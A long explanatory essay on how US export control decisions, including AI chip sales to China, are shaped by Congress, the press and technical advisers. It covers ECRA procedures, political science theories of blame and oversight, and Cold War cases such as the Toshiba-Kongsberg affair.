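# How AI security and export decisions get made under legislative and press pressure

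## Who decides on technology exports, who presses them and who advises

An export control is a rule against sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without government permission. Governments apply these rules to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, encryption programs, satellites and the chips used to train AI models. In the United States, the State Department handles most arms exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles dual-use exports, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy review its work.

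Most of these decisions concern a single shipment and get no press coverage. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, according to its annual report to Congress. A few decisions, though, involve senators, reporters, company executives and the president. Four questions help compare these cases with the routine ones: who pressed for and against a restriction, who had the legal power to decide, what the technical advisers said and whether anyone followed their advice, and whether Congress or another official later undid the decision.

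"Public pressure" means demands from legislators, the press or public opinion that a decision-maker must answer in public. An "insulated" decision is one that officials made before legislators, the press or the public knew of it, though the president or a company may still have pressured those officials.

### What Congress handed over

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. It is now codified in the U.S. Code as *Export Control Reform* (2019). The act gives authority to the president, who "shall control" exports, and the Commerce Secretary exercises it on the president's behalf, "in consultation with" the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. BIS can therefore keep lists of controlled items and of foreign organisations that threaten national security,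 and it can require licences, attach conditions to them and revoke them.

US export controls cover more than shipments leaving the country. A company "exports" controlled source code when it shows the code to a foreign visitor in California, and a dealer in Singapore "reexports" an American chip by shipping it to a third country. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison.

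Congress also wrote the aims of export controls into law, and those aims conflict. Officials are to restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, but only after full consideration of the economic impact, only to the extent necessary, and with regard for keeping American companies competitive. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), by Fergusson and Kerr of the Congressional Research Service, describes this balancing as a decades-old problem. Both sides of a dispute can quote the statute. Fox News reported that Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, cited the clause on military potential when he objected in December 2025 to sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to China. A defender of the sales could have cited the clause on competitiveness.

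Two procedural provisions shape how pressure works more than the law's aims do. First, Congress exempted export controls from the general law that requires agencies to take public comment before they regulate and lets companies challenge the result in court. BIS can therefore write a rule in private and put it into force on the day of publication, and a chipmaker that loses a market overnight cannot challenge the rule through an ordinary lawsuit. Officials must still allow a comment period when identifying "emerging and foundational technologies". Second, the president must notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees in advance of any proposed change to the export regulations and explain the reasons, but the change does not need their approval.

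### Four instruments

A **public rule** changes what everyone may ship. BIS drafts the text, clears it with other departments and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. BIS has no deadline for finishing a draft, so a rule can take a long time to appear. It can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, and the notice in the Federal Register (2025) included instructions for commenters, such as how to mark business secrets before the rest of a comment was posted online.

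BIS can also use a rule to change how officials judge later applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant shows good cause, whereas "case-by-case review" starts without that presumption. In January 2026, BIS moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

A **licence** is permission for one particular export, and it is the least public of the four. Congress barred BIS from publishing applications, licences or the reasoning behind them, and exempted them from freedom-of-information requests, unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release serves the national interest. BIS approves most applications, including 85 per cent of nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The average wait that year was 38 days. Chip exporters may well wait longer. *Delays and Uncertainty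 in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports far longer waits among surveyed companies, a sample that leaned towards semiconductors.

American suppliers need a licence to send controlled goods to foreign organisations that BIS has put on its **Entity List**, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. BIS publishes each organisation's name and licensing policy in the Federal Register, so the organisation, its competitors and its government all learn of the listing at the same time.

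An **is-informed letter** is the fastest instrument. BIS writes to tell a company that it now needs a licence for certain goods or customers, and the requirement takes effect immediately. BIS publishes nothing about it. The duty to notify the two committees in advance covers amendments to the regulations, so it appears not to cover these letters. The public may learn of a letter only if the recipient has to inform its shareholders, as in 2022, when Nvidia disclosed a new licence requirement on its sales to China in a filing.

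### Votes and appeals

The licensing steps below come from BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of its regulations that governs applications.

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS approves, signals a denial or refers the application | 9 |
| Referral | Defense, Energy and State each recommend approval or denial | 30 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, after hearing the departments | 14, plus 5 to appeal |
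| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11, plus 5 to appeal |
| Export Administration Review Board (cabinet level) | Majority vote, with the Commerce Secretary in the chair | 11, plus 5 to appeal |
| President | The president alone | No limit |

The days add up to 90, and BIS must settle an application or send it to the president within that time. The count pauses while BIS waits for the applicant to answer questions, for a check on the buyer abroad or for a foreign government's assurances, so a contested case can last much longer.

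A department that wants to stop a sale must send BIS a reasoned recommendation within 30 days, or BIS treats it as having no objection. If the chair of the Operating Committee overrules its objection, a Senate-confirmed official must sign any appeal and cite the law and regulation behind it. The head of the department must sign the next appeal. A Pentagon engineer who thinks a chip is too dangerous to sell therefore needs an assistant secretary, and then the Secretary of Defense, to take time over that one chip and use up some goodwill at Commerce, so most disagreements presumably end well below the cabinet.

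The chair of the Operating Committee has unusual power. According to BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)*, the chair hears the departments and then decides without a vote. Congress made an exception in ECRA for jet engine technology, commercial communications satellites and emerging or foundational technologies, on which the committee may decide by majority vote.

President Clinton set up this ladder by executive order in 1995 (Federal Register, 1995). In ECRA, Congress said only that licensing "should be consistent with" his order. A later president could replace that order with another without asking Congress.

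Listings follow a different process, in which the End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense (which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025), Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, in CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the regulations, sets out the procedure. Any member may propose a name. The committee votes within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, and a department that disagrees with the result can appeal through the same steps, up to the president. A majority can add a name, but removing one or changing its terms takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list unless the others appeal.

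### Holding the pen

Formally, Commerce has one vote among four or five on a listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different picture in November 2026, shortly after Commerce was criticized for not listing Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over whether it had passed Nvidia chips to China. He said that the Treasury, State, the War Department and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that the company belonged on the list, "but Commerce has the pen", as quoted in Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026).

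The regulations partly support him. The Trade Representative has no seat on the committee, but State, Defense and the Treasury would make three votes of five. If the Treasury had no vote in the case, a two-two tie would have sent the question up to the next level. Commerce could not have won by voting no, but it could have delayed the decision at two points. The 30 days start only when the chair, a Commerce official, circulates a proposal, and the chair has no deadline for doing so. After the vote, BIS drafts the amendment, again with no deadline. If the committee prefers an is-informed letter, the chair prepares it and a deputy assistant secretary at Commerce signs it. Bessent's account doesn't make clear whether any department ever made a formal proposal. If none did, the other departments share some of the blame for the delay.

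BIS's control of the process matters as much in licensing as in drafting rules. It decides applications without referring them to other departments where it can, and those departments may waive review of whole categories. A department can appeal a decision, but it has much less to appeal when BIS holds an application back. According to Transport Topics, managers told licensing officers early in 2025 to stop processing applications altogether, and the pause lasted for months.

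### What Congress can do

The lightest tool is a letter, which any member can write and BIS can answer vaguely or late. A letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July 2026 accused BIS of letting its work come to a halt, put the average licensing time at 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and complained that BIS was ignoring a "statutory" limit of 90 days. That limit comes from the executive order and the regulations. In ECRA itself, Congress expressed only a non-binding preference for decisions within about 30 days. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) also found BIS slower on licences and less engaged with the public than before, and attributed this partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

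Letters from Congress carry more weight when they come from the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction. Under ECRA, BIS must give either of them any information it has obtained under the export laws, including licence applications, on request. Minority parties rarely have such a power, though it covers documents and does not entitle anyone to an explanation. Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, relied on it when he and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the administration had agreed to sell the H200.

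At a hearing, members can put an official on the record. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a committee that H200 shipments to China had begun in very small volumes, which outsiders had no way to check. A committee can also subpoena documents and witnesses. The majority party controls that power, so chairs seldom use it against a president of their own party. If an official refuses to comply, enforcing the subpoena can involve a long court fight.

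Members who receive confidential licence files may disclose them only if the full committee finds that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest". The House Foreign Affairs Committee made that finding in November 2026, in the case that Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Since August 2025, an amendment has also required BIS to send committees a yearly report on licence applications that involve listed organisations, as Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) explains. Committees no longer have to ask for this information, but the amendment gives them no access to files that they could not already request.

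Congress can also change the law, usually through the defence bill, because it passes every year and presidents are reluctant to veto it. One small change, in the bill of December 2022, added foreign "security" services to the military and intelligence services that Americans may not freely assist, according to the later text of the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*. Other proposals would have shifted power between departments. When the House was considering the fiscal 2022 bill, a member offered an amendment that would have let any one department's view prevail in the Operating Committee. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* warned that the amendment could politicise licensing. Under the regulations as of March 2026, the committee's chair still made the decision.

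Congress's most intrusive tool is the power to review individual sales. Since 1976, the president has had to give Congress 30 days' notice of a large arms sale (15 for close allies), and Congress can pass a resolution to stop it. The nearest equivalent for dual-use goods covers only exports to countries that the State Department has designated as sponsors of terrorism, and it gives committees notice but no vote. The AI OVERWATCH Act, proposed in 2026, would extend the arms model to AI chips.

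Applying the arms-sale model to chips may not give Congress much power to block exports. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval of arms sales in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), none of which blocked a sale, since a president can veto them. Congress has more influence earlier, when the State Department by custom shows the committees a planned sale in confidence, 20 to 40 days ahead. If a chair or senior minority member places a "hold", the department generally waits and negotiates. Because this is only a custom, the committee had no remedy when the Trump administration overrode a hold on $8 billion of arms for Israel in February 2025. Khawam doubts that the custom would carry over to chips while the president opposes any such review.

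### What reporters add

Reporters cannot see licensing files, so they depend on sources, documents those sources hand over and company filings. Evidence of the 2025 licensing pause, for example, came from one unnamed person and photographs of a licensing officer's written procedures. Reporters matter most when officials have not acted, because quietly holding back a listing leaves no public notice. In June 2026, as The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) recalls, Reuters reported that the administration was holding off on adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT to the Entity List.

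Leaks are biased because the source chooses which documents to release, and BIS normally cannot respond by publishing the rest of the file. A story based on leaks can therefore establish that a dispute exists without showing which side had the better technical case.

### Advisers and the question of a veto

BIS has its own technical advisory committees, which the Commerce Secretary appoints under the general statute on outside advisers. Many members come from industry. They know better than most officials what a machine can do and whether a foreign rival sells the same thing, but they often work for the firms that would lose the sale. ECRA directs one of these committees, the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee, to identify technologies that may emerge over the next five or ten years. Congress recommended that at least half its members hold security clearances and exempted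 it from the usual requirement to meet in public, so there may be no public record of its advice.

The Energy Department's national laboratories and the military's laboratories have no separate role under ECRA. They advise their departments, which hold the votes, and their scientists cannot appeal if a secretary disregards their opinion. The same applies to the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes and belongs to the Defense Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, is part of Commerce, but ECRA gives it no role in licensing. Think tanks have no more standing than any citizen. They comment on rules, testify and publish, often after the decision. Critics at the Center for a New American Security and the Council on Foreign Relations argued that nobody could enforce the safeguards in the H200 rule of January 2026,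 but BIS had already issued it.

None of these advisers can block a decision under ECRA. Where the law mentions advice, it requires officials to consider it but not to follow it. The process of identifying emerging technologies must "be informed by" the advisory committees. When an application concerns such a technology, the Commerce Secretary must "take into account" what the Director of National Intelligence reports about the threat, but can disagree with it. Even Defense, which votes on licences and listings, can be outvoted, and can then only appeal to the president.

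The regulations make one narrow exception, for satellites sent abroad for launch. The exporter must get the National Security Agency's approval of a plan to protect the encryption on board, and the Defense Department's approval of a plan for the other technology. The National Security Agency can therefore block such an export by refusing approval.

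## What political scientists expect when a decision becomes public

Because advisers can rarely block an export decision, the outcome depends on what the deciding officials want and what they fear. Both can change once reporters and legislators find out about a case. Scholars of politics and law have several explanations for this, but most of them were studying other subjects, such as company takeovers, toxic waste and welfare cuts. Some of their arguments need adjusting before they apply to chip export licences.

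### Alarms and patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), the best-known account of how Congress watches agencies, compares two methods. In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress and their staff look for problems by reading an agency's documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch the agency, such as access to its records and the right to sue it, and members step in when somebody objects.

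McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that members of Congress want re-election and therefore seek credit and avoid blame. Looking for problems through routine patrols takes time and mostly turns up things no voter cares about. An alarm is a complaint from a constituent who has already done the monitoring and will be grateful for help, so members should prefer alarms. In her MIT lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, the political scientist Asya Magazinnik sets out the optimistic conclusion that agencies are highly accountable to Congress, even if Congress seems to pay them little attention. Officials who expect a complaint may also behave well enough to prevent one.

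Export licensing has few of these alarms, because Congress closed the licence files to the public and exempted BIS from ordinary lawsuits. A company that BIS refuses still knows what it has lost and can call the member of Congress for its factory's district. But outsiders get no notice when BIS approves a sale that will help a foreign army, and any harm comes years later and falls on the whole country. Congress is therefore likely to hear routinely that BIS is too slow or too strict, as in the letter that the Senate Banking Committee posted in July 2026, and to hear that it is too lax only when a reporter, a leaker or an unhappy department speaks up.

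Later researchers found more patrolling than this account suggests. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, concluded that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) also describe committees that spend considerable resources on monitoring, though they agree that chairs often react to dissatisfied groups or to failures that the press has sensationalised. Members still gain more from reacting. Political scientists noticed decades ago that routine oversight earns members little at elections, while responding to an alarm gets them into the headlines (Brookings, *Congressional Oversight*, 2016).

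Party loyalty can also keep Congress from responding to an alarm. Studying congressional oversight of the Iraq war, Kriner (2009) found that the majority's partisan interests were the main barrier to sustained scrutiny of the executive. When Congress did investigate, it shifted public opinion and put pressure on the president. An export scandal may therefore have little effect while the president's party runs the relevant committee, but a large one if a chair breaks with the party.

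### The arithmetic of blame

In his 1986 article *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians work harder to avoid blame than to earn credit because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. They keep awkward questions off the agenda, pass them to somebody else, find a scapegoat or join the popular side. They may even give up discretion that could have won them credit, because nobody can blame them for a choice they did not have. By this argument, an official might welcome a rigid export ban from Congress.

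An example with invented numbers shows how far this can pull an official away from the national interest. Suppose a company wants to sell machines abroad, and the sale would bring the country 10 points in revenue and jobs. If the buyer passes the machines to a weapons laboratory, the country loses 300 points. At a 1 per cent chance of diversion, the expected loss is 3 points, leaving an expected net gain of 7. The country gains on average as long as the chance of diversion is below 10/300, or about 3.3 per cent.

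The official who signs the licence faces different stakes. Approval earns the official 1 point for the company's thanks, while a scandal loses 200 points through hearings, headlines and perhaps a lost job. A refusal scores 0, since hardly anyone hears of it. At the same 1 per cent risk, approval is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to the official, who therefore refuses. The official approves only when the risk is below 1/200, or 0.5 per cent, and turns down every sale with a risk between 0.5 and 3.3 per cent, although the country would gain on average from each. Other figures would also produce a gap whenever a scandal is worse for the official, relative to the thanks, than a diversion is for the country, relative to the gain (here 200 to 1 against 30 to 1).

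Refusing a sale can do harm, because the buyer may turn to a foreign rival, which then has more money to develop its next machine. Few people notice this harm, because a sale that never happened gives newspapers nothing to photograph. *Precautions against What?* (Sunstein 2005) argues more generally that precautions create hazards of their own, and that people focus on whichever risks come most easily to mind.

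There are two reasons to doubt this calculation. First, politicians may overrate the danger. *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* (Wenzelburger 2014) reports that voters do not seem to systematically punish governments that cut welfare, a standard example of a risky decision. Officials who overestimate the risk can still act on their fear of blame, so this finding casts more doubt on whether the fear is justified than on whether it affects decisions. Second, BIS approves most applications, which seems inconsistent with an agency trying to avoid blame. But exporters may not apply for sales they expect BIS to refuse, and many diversions may never come to light.

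If reporters uncover only one diversion in ten, a scandal becomes a tenth as likely, and the official will approve sales with a risk of up to 5 per cent. The country's limit is 3.3 per cent, so the official who was too cautious is now too lax. With these numbers, the official's limit matches the country's when about 15 per cent of diversions become public. More publicity improves the official's decisions up to that point and makes the official too cautious beyond it.

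### Companies, presidents and attention

Companies have their own reasons to avoid public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. He found that the public rarely paid attention to these rules despite the high stakes, and that political parties mostly stayed away, so organised managers got to write them. They relied on lobbying skill and legislators' deference, which Culpepper considers more important than campaign donations.

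*Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, by the sociologists Glenn Morgan and Christian Ibsen, quotes the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's conclusion that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares. The same argument applies to chip exports. An exporter's engineers know what a chip can do and most legislators don't, so a legislator with no other source of information tends to believe the engineers. Once a sale is in the news, rivals, critics and voters give that legislator reasons to check.

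Morgan and Ibsen add that people construct salience, so it is not a fixed property of a policy area. An exporter can present a sale as a dull question of technical thresholds, and an opponent can present it as arming an enemy. This makes it hard to compare loud decisions with quiet ones, because somebody chose to publicise the loud ones, perhaps because the sale was larger or the official's reasoning was weaker. Comparing the same case before and after the first big story removes part of this bias, since the chip, the buyer and much of the evidence stay the same.

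In their 2015 book *Sailing the Water's Edge*, Helen Milner and Dustin Tingley argue that presidents have the most control over foreign policy when a measure creates few clear winners and losers at home and when the president knows more than Congress. Their main example is sending troops abroad. When a measure hits particular industries, as trade policy does, the losers organise and Congress gets involved. Ideological division between the parties further weakens the president's control.

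Export controls have features of both. The president has the intelligence reports and broad powers under ECRA, but a ban on one chip can cost one company billions of dollars. From Milner and Tingley's work, we would expect a president who wants a control to call it a matter of national security and the company that would lose the sale to call it a matter of trade, because each has a stronger position under that framing. Publicity alone matters less here than in Culpepper's account, because an organised industry can bring in Congress even when the public isn't interested.

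### How an alarm grows

Public alarm about some risks grows beyond what the evidence supports. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from a finding in cognitive psychology that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of an example, so a vivid story makes a danger seem more likely. Two social processes can then multiply the effect. In an informational cascade, people who know little take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. In a reputational cascade, people join in or keep quiet to avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think. Kuran and Sunstein call the combination an availability cascade, in which each person who repeats the claim makes it easier to remember and harder to dispute.

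In a hypothetical case, a newspaper cites one unnamed official in reporting that smuggled American chips are in a foreign military laboratory. Ten other outlets repeat the story. A senator who has never seen a licence file reasons that eleven newsrooms can't all be wrong, and calls for a ban. A second senator has heard a briefing that casts doubt on the report but stays silent, seeing nothing to gain from looking soft. A week later, dozens of public statements still rest on one official's account.

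Everyone in this example is behaving reasonably. Kuran and Sunstein stress that a person with little information can rationally follow others, and that people with good information of their own are the ones who can resist doing so. Almost nobody outside government has that information about export licensing. Secrecy protects officials from routine scrutiny, but it probably also makes them more vulnerable when a story breaks.

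Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", people who try to start a cascade to advance an agenda, whether selfish or altruistic. They may work for companies, campaign groups, newspapers or the government itself. Their campaigns often do good by overcoming public indifference to a neglected problem, but Kuran and Sunstein count the scare over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples, among the harmful cascades. The spread of a claim is therefore no guide to its truth. A better guide is whether later reports added independent evidence, such as shipping records or court filings, or only cited earlier reports.

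### The dispute over shielding experts

Kuran and Sunstein wanted to protect civil servants from mass demands for new regulation. They also proposed an accessible database of scientific information about risks, so that people would rely less on popular misperceptions. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, had made a similar argument in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. In his account, public alarm leads Congress to write strict laws, agencies facing uncertain science apply them cautiously, and the resulting rules add to public mistrust.

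Breyer illustrated the waste with a toxic dump in New Hampshire. After most of the cleanup was done, a court case turned on whether to spend another $9.3 million to burn the remaining soil. Burning it would have made it safe for children to eat small amounts of dirt there on 245 days a year instead of 70. The site was a swamp, and no children played in it. He proposed a small, prestigious corps of career officials who would rotate through several agencies and Congress and compare risks across programmes. They would have enough political protection to shift effort to where it saved more lives.

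The legal scholar Dan Kahan and three co-authors attacked this way of thinking in *Fear of Democracy*, a 2006 review of a book in which Sunstein had defended a stronger role for expert regulators. They argued that both experts and the public judge dangers according to their values, including their ideas about how society should be organised. When the two groups disagree, the public may hold different values rather than be mistaken. An agency that dismisses the public's view as an error settles a political dispute in the experts' favour without a vote.

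How far each side is right about export controls depends on the question officials are answering. Engineers can estimate how fast a chip is, or whether a foreign company could build an equivalent within two years, and public fear doesn't improve those estimates. But engineering can't settle how much American revenue is worth giving up to slow another country's military. Congress left that judgement to officials when it wrote conflicting aims into ECRA. Decisions involve both kinds of question, often in the same memo.

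There is also a practical reason to doubt that there are neutral experts to shield. Magazinnik summarises a model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, which assumes that government cannot match private pay, so most people who just want a salary have no reason to master a difficult subject. Those who do master it care strongly about the policy, and they make the effort only if they will have discretion to act on what they learn. An agency ends up either with clerks who know little and leave often or with experts who have strong opinions. This counts against Breyer's corps. It also counts against letting senators and cabinet secretaries take over every important case, because BIS's engineers would then have less reason to learn about chips.

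### Insulation from whom?

Breyer and his critics argued mostly about the public and Congress. An official whom neither is watching can still get a call from the White House or a company's chief executive. The earlier arithmetic can include this pressure. If refusing the licence loses the official 5 points because the company has influence with the president, the official will accept much more risk before refusing it.

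| How many diversions become public | Highest risk approved if refusal costs nothing | Highest risk approved if refusal costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5% | 3% |
| One in ten | 5% | 30% |

The country should still approve a sale only if the chance of diversion is below 3.3 per cent. An official who is under pressure from the president and ignored by the press will approve a sale with a 30 per cent chance of diversion, on which the country loses 80 points on average. When both the press and the president are watching, the official's limit is close to the country's, but only because of the numbers chosen for this example, since opposing political pressures need not cancel out.

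In a later essay on populism, Culpepper gives a reason to take the bottom right-hand cell seriously. He argues that attacks on elites and experts turn some of business's usual strengths into weaknesses. Yet populist parties in power are no more averse to backroom deals with companies than other parties are. A government can therefore be noisy in public and still give companies private access. Knowing that a decision was "insulated" doesn't help much in predicting which way it will lean unless we also know who could still reach the official.

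### What officials use advisers for

Officials under any of these pressures may ask for technical advice for different reasons, the simplest being that they don't know the answer. In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of recognised specialists who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and the purpose of policy. Governments turn to them when a problem is new and uncertain, and their advice can change what officials think their country's interests are. If that was their reason for asking, one would expect the record to show that officials asked before choosing, gave the advisers the relevant data and changed something afterwards. The clearest sign is a decision that went against what the official had wanted.

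Officials may also want support for a choice they have already made. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), Christina Boswell studied immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Commission, and distinguished using research to solve problems from using it to back up a preferred policy or make an organisation look competent. Timing is usually the clearest sign that officials want support, because they request the study after the decision. They may also choose an adviser whose views they know, or quote the conclusion without its caveats.

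Support of this sort can be genuine. Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisory committees in American regulation, showed that scientists and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins. A good committee produces what she called "serviceable truth", knowledge sound enough to act on even though research continues. Its approval helps the agency because the committee could have withheld it. For export controls, this suggests asking whether an adviser has ever said no to the same officials, and what happened next.

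An official who fears blame can also shift responsibility to advisers, which follows from Weaver's strategies of passing the buck and finding a scapegoat. Such an official would ask for a yes-or-no finding instead of an assessment, and would mention the adviser most often after something went wrong. Advisers can rarely block an export, so a claim that one of them made the decision is nearly always wrong.

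One case can contain all of these uses, and confidentiality hides many of them. If the published record contains no advice, officials may have taken none or taken it in private.

### Four predictions

If these scholars are right, four things should happen when an export decision comes under public pressure.

Officials are expected to decide faster once a decision becomes public, because delay becomes a reason to blame them. A fair test compares how long the question had been waiting before the first prominent story or letter from legislators with how long officials took to decide afterwards. Officials could instead stall by ordering a review, which is one way to keep a question off the agenda, and that would count against the prediction. The comparison should also account for the instrument used, since an is-informed letter is quicker to issue than a rule.

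Political scientists would expect officials to lean towards restriction when a decision becomes public. This follows from the blame calculation and from Culpepper's claim that companies lose influence when the public pays attention. The prediction would be wrong if officials loosened a control during an outcry over the dangers of the technology it covers. A president who openly wants the sale is a harder test of the prediction, because officials then also face blame for refusing.

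Political scientists expect officials to use technical advice mainly to justify what they have already decided. Pressure leaves officials less time to consult experts and makes it more useful to cite one at a press conference. Evidence that advisers changed the terms of a decision after the story broke would count against this expectation, particularly if they made the decision less strict than legislators demanded.

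The resulting controls should outlast the alarm that prompted them, because whoever lifts a restriction takes the blame for anything that later goes wrong, while whoever leaves it in place risks little. Removing a name from the Entity List is harder still because it takes a unanimous vote. But a control can also last because it works, so its survival is weak evidence of blame avoidance unless the original reasons for it have weakened. The satellite controls described under "1998 to 2014: satellites after the Cox report" lasted long enough to check whether their original reasons had weakened.

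## 1976 to 2000: machine tools, supercomputers and encryption

During the Cold War, the United States restricted what Western companies could sell to the Soviet bloc, and it needed its allies to do the same. They coordinated through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris. Its members agreed on a list of strategic goods, and each government enforced it under its own laws. By the mid-1970s European and Japanese companies made many of the listed products, and American exporters complained that Washington was slower and stricter than its allies. The Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board, its panel of outside scientists and industrialists, which controls still protected the American lead.

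### Know-how before products

J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired the task force. Its four subcommittees, mostly company executives, studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), which became known as the Bucy report, concluded that officials should worry less about selling finished products than about teaching a rival how to design and make them. A Soviet buyer who gets a factory and training from American engineers, rather than a single computer, can design the next model, and Washington cannot take that knowledge back.

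The task force ranked 17 ways of passing on technology, with turnkey factories, which the seller hands over ready to run, at the top. Product sales without technical data were near the bottom, because engineers who take a product apart can rarely work out how to make it. Commerce officials seemed to give every application equal attention, which left them little time for the dangerous ones.

Bucy's group wanted to control products with direct military significance. It also singled out "keystone" equipment, the one machine that completes a production line whose other parts anyone can buy. Computer-controlled machines often fell into this category. The task force gave no weight to a buyer's promise to use such a machine for civilian work. Sellers had to report their customers' violations, though they had good commercial reasons not to.

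The executives were recommending that the government lift export controls on most of what their own companies sold. Strict limits on know-how would also have suited them, since some American companies were selling abroad methods that their competitors regarded as trade secrets. But the task force also included officials from the CIA and the Pentagon's research agency, and know-how can't be taken back once it has been taught, whatever the executives stood to gain from saying so.

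Congress adopted half of the advice in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which copied the task force's categories almost word for word and told the Defense Department to list the critical technologies. The department's list ran to hundreds of pages. The task force had also recommended dropping controls on ordinary products to offset the extra scrutiny of know-how, but the government was slower to do this.

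### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1981 a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB bought four machines for cutting ship propellers from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, for $17.4 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, each machine was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. The machines could cut along nine axes at once, which made the blades smoother and the propeller quieter. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied computer controls. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling a simpler model, which CoCom allowed, to a civilian electricity project. Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union eight propeller machines by 1984.

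These were keystone machines, and the buyer's stated purpose was as worthless as Bucy's group had warned. American intelligence learned of the sales in 1986. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's journal by an unnamed analyst who worked on the case, sets out the sequence. American officials complained to Tokyo in 1986 and again that December, and Japan denied everything, the second time using information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987. Japan started one only in April, after American newspapers had reported the story, and admitted the violations within about three months. Private diplomacy had therefore been enough to get Norway to act, but Japan acted only once Congress and the press were involved.

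Congress then went much further than the administration wanted. On 1 July 1987, nine members smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, according to *The Return of Export Controls*. The Senate had just voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba's goods from the American market, and the House approved sanctions of its own. The Senate's ban would have lasted two to five years and covered televisions and computers as well as machine tools, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. Japan's trade minister flew to Washington to plead against it and called the atmosphere "extremely severe".

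The evidence that the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter was weaker than the speeches suggested. The Reagan administration accepted that the sale had done damage. But Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had French equipment that could do the same work, and Norwegian police named companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain suspected of similar sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The Soviet navy also launched the first of its much quieter Akula submarines in 1984, the year of Toshiba Machine's last deliveries, so its designers must have planned the boat long before. Quietness also depends on how engineers mount the machinery inside the hull. The machines probably helped the Soviets make good propellers faster and in greater numbers, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies could say how much of the improvement came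 from Toshiba.

The punishment depended partly on who at Toshiba knew about the sales. The Christian Science Monitor reported that lawyers hired by Toshiba found that Toshiba Machine's top management had knowingly authorised them, but the parent company denied any knowledge. In August 1987 the CIA found strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent had itself passed microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Officials who opposed sanctions did not welcome the finding. The CIA analyst recalls that a senior diplomat accused him of undermining relations with Japan, and that an assistant secretary of defense accused the agency of convicting Toshiba in a newspaper. Colin Powell, then a senior White House official, reportedly left a briefing unconvinced. Pressure on the CIA to revise its assessment peaked in March 1988, but the analyst says the agency did not give way.

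Officials and members of Congress used the technical evidence selectively. Defense officials leaked it to argue for more spending on submarines. State Department officials rushed it to Tokyo while it helped their position, then insisted on slow reviews by all the intelligence agencies once it began to hurt. Members of Congress leaked the parts that supported sanctions. Political scientists would expect officials under pressure to use experts this way, but in this case the argument for sanctions survived because the experts refused to change their finding.

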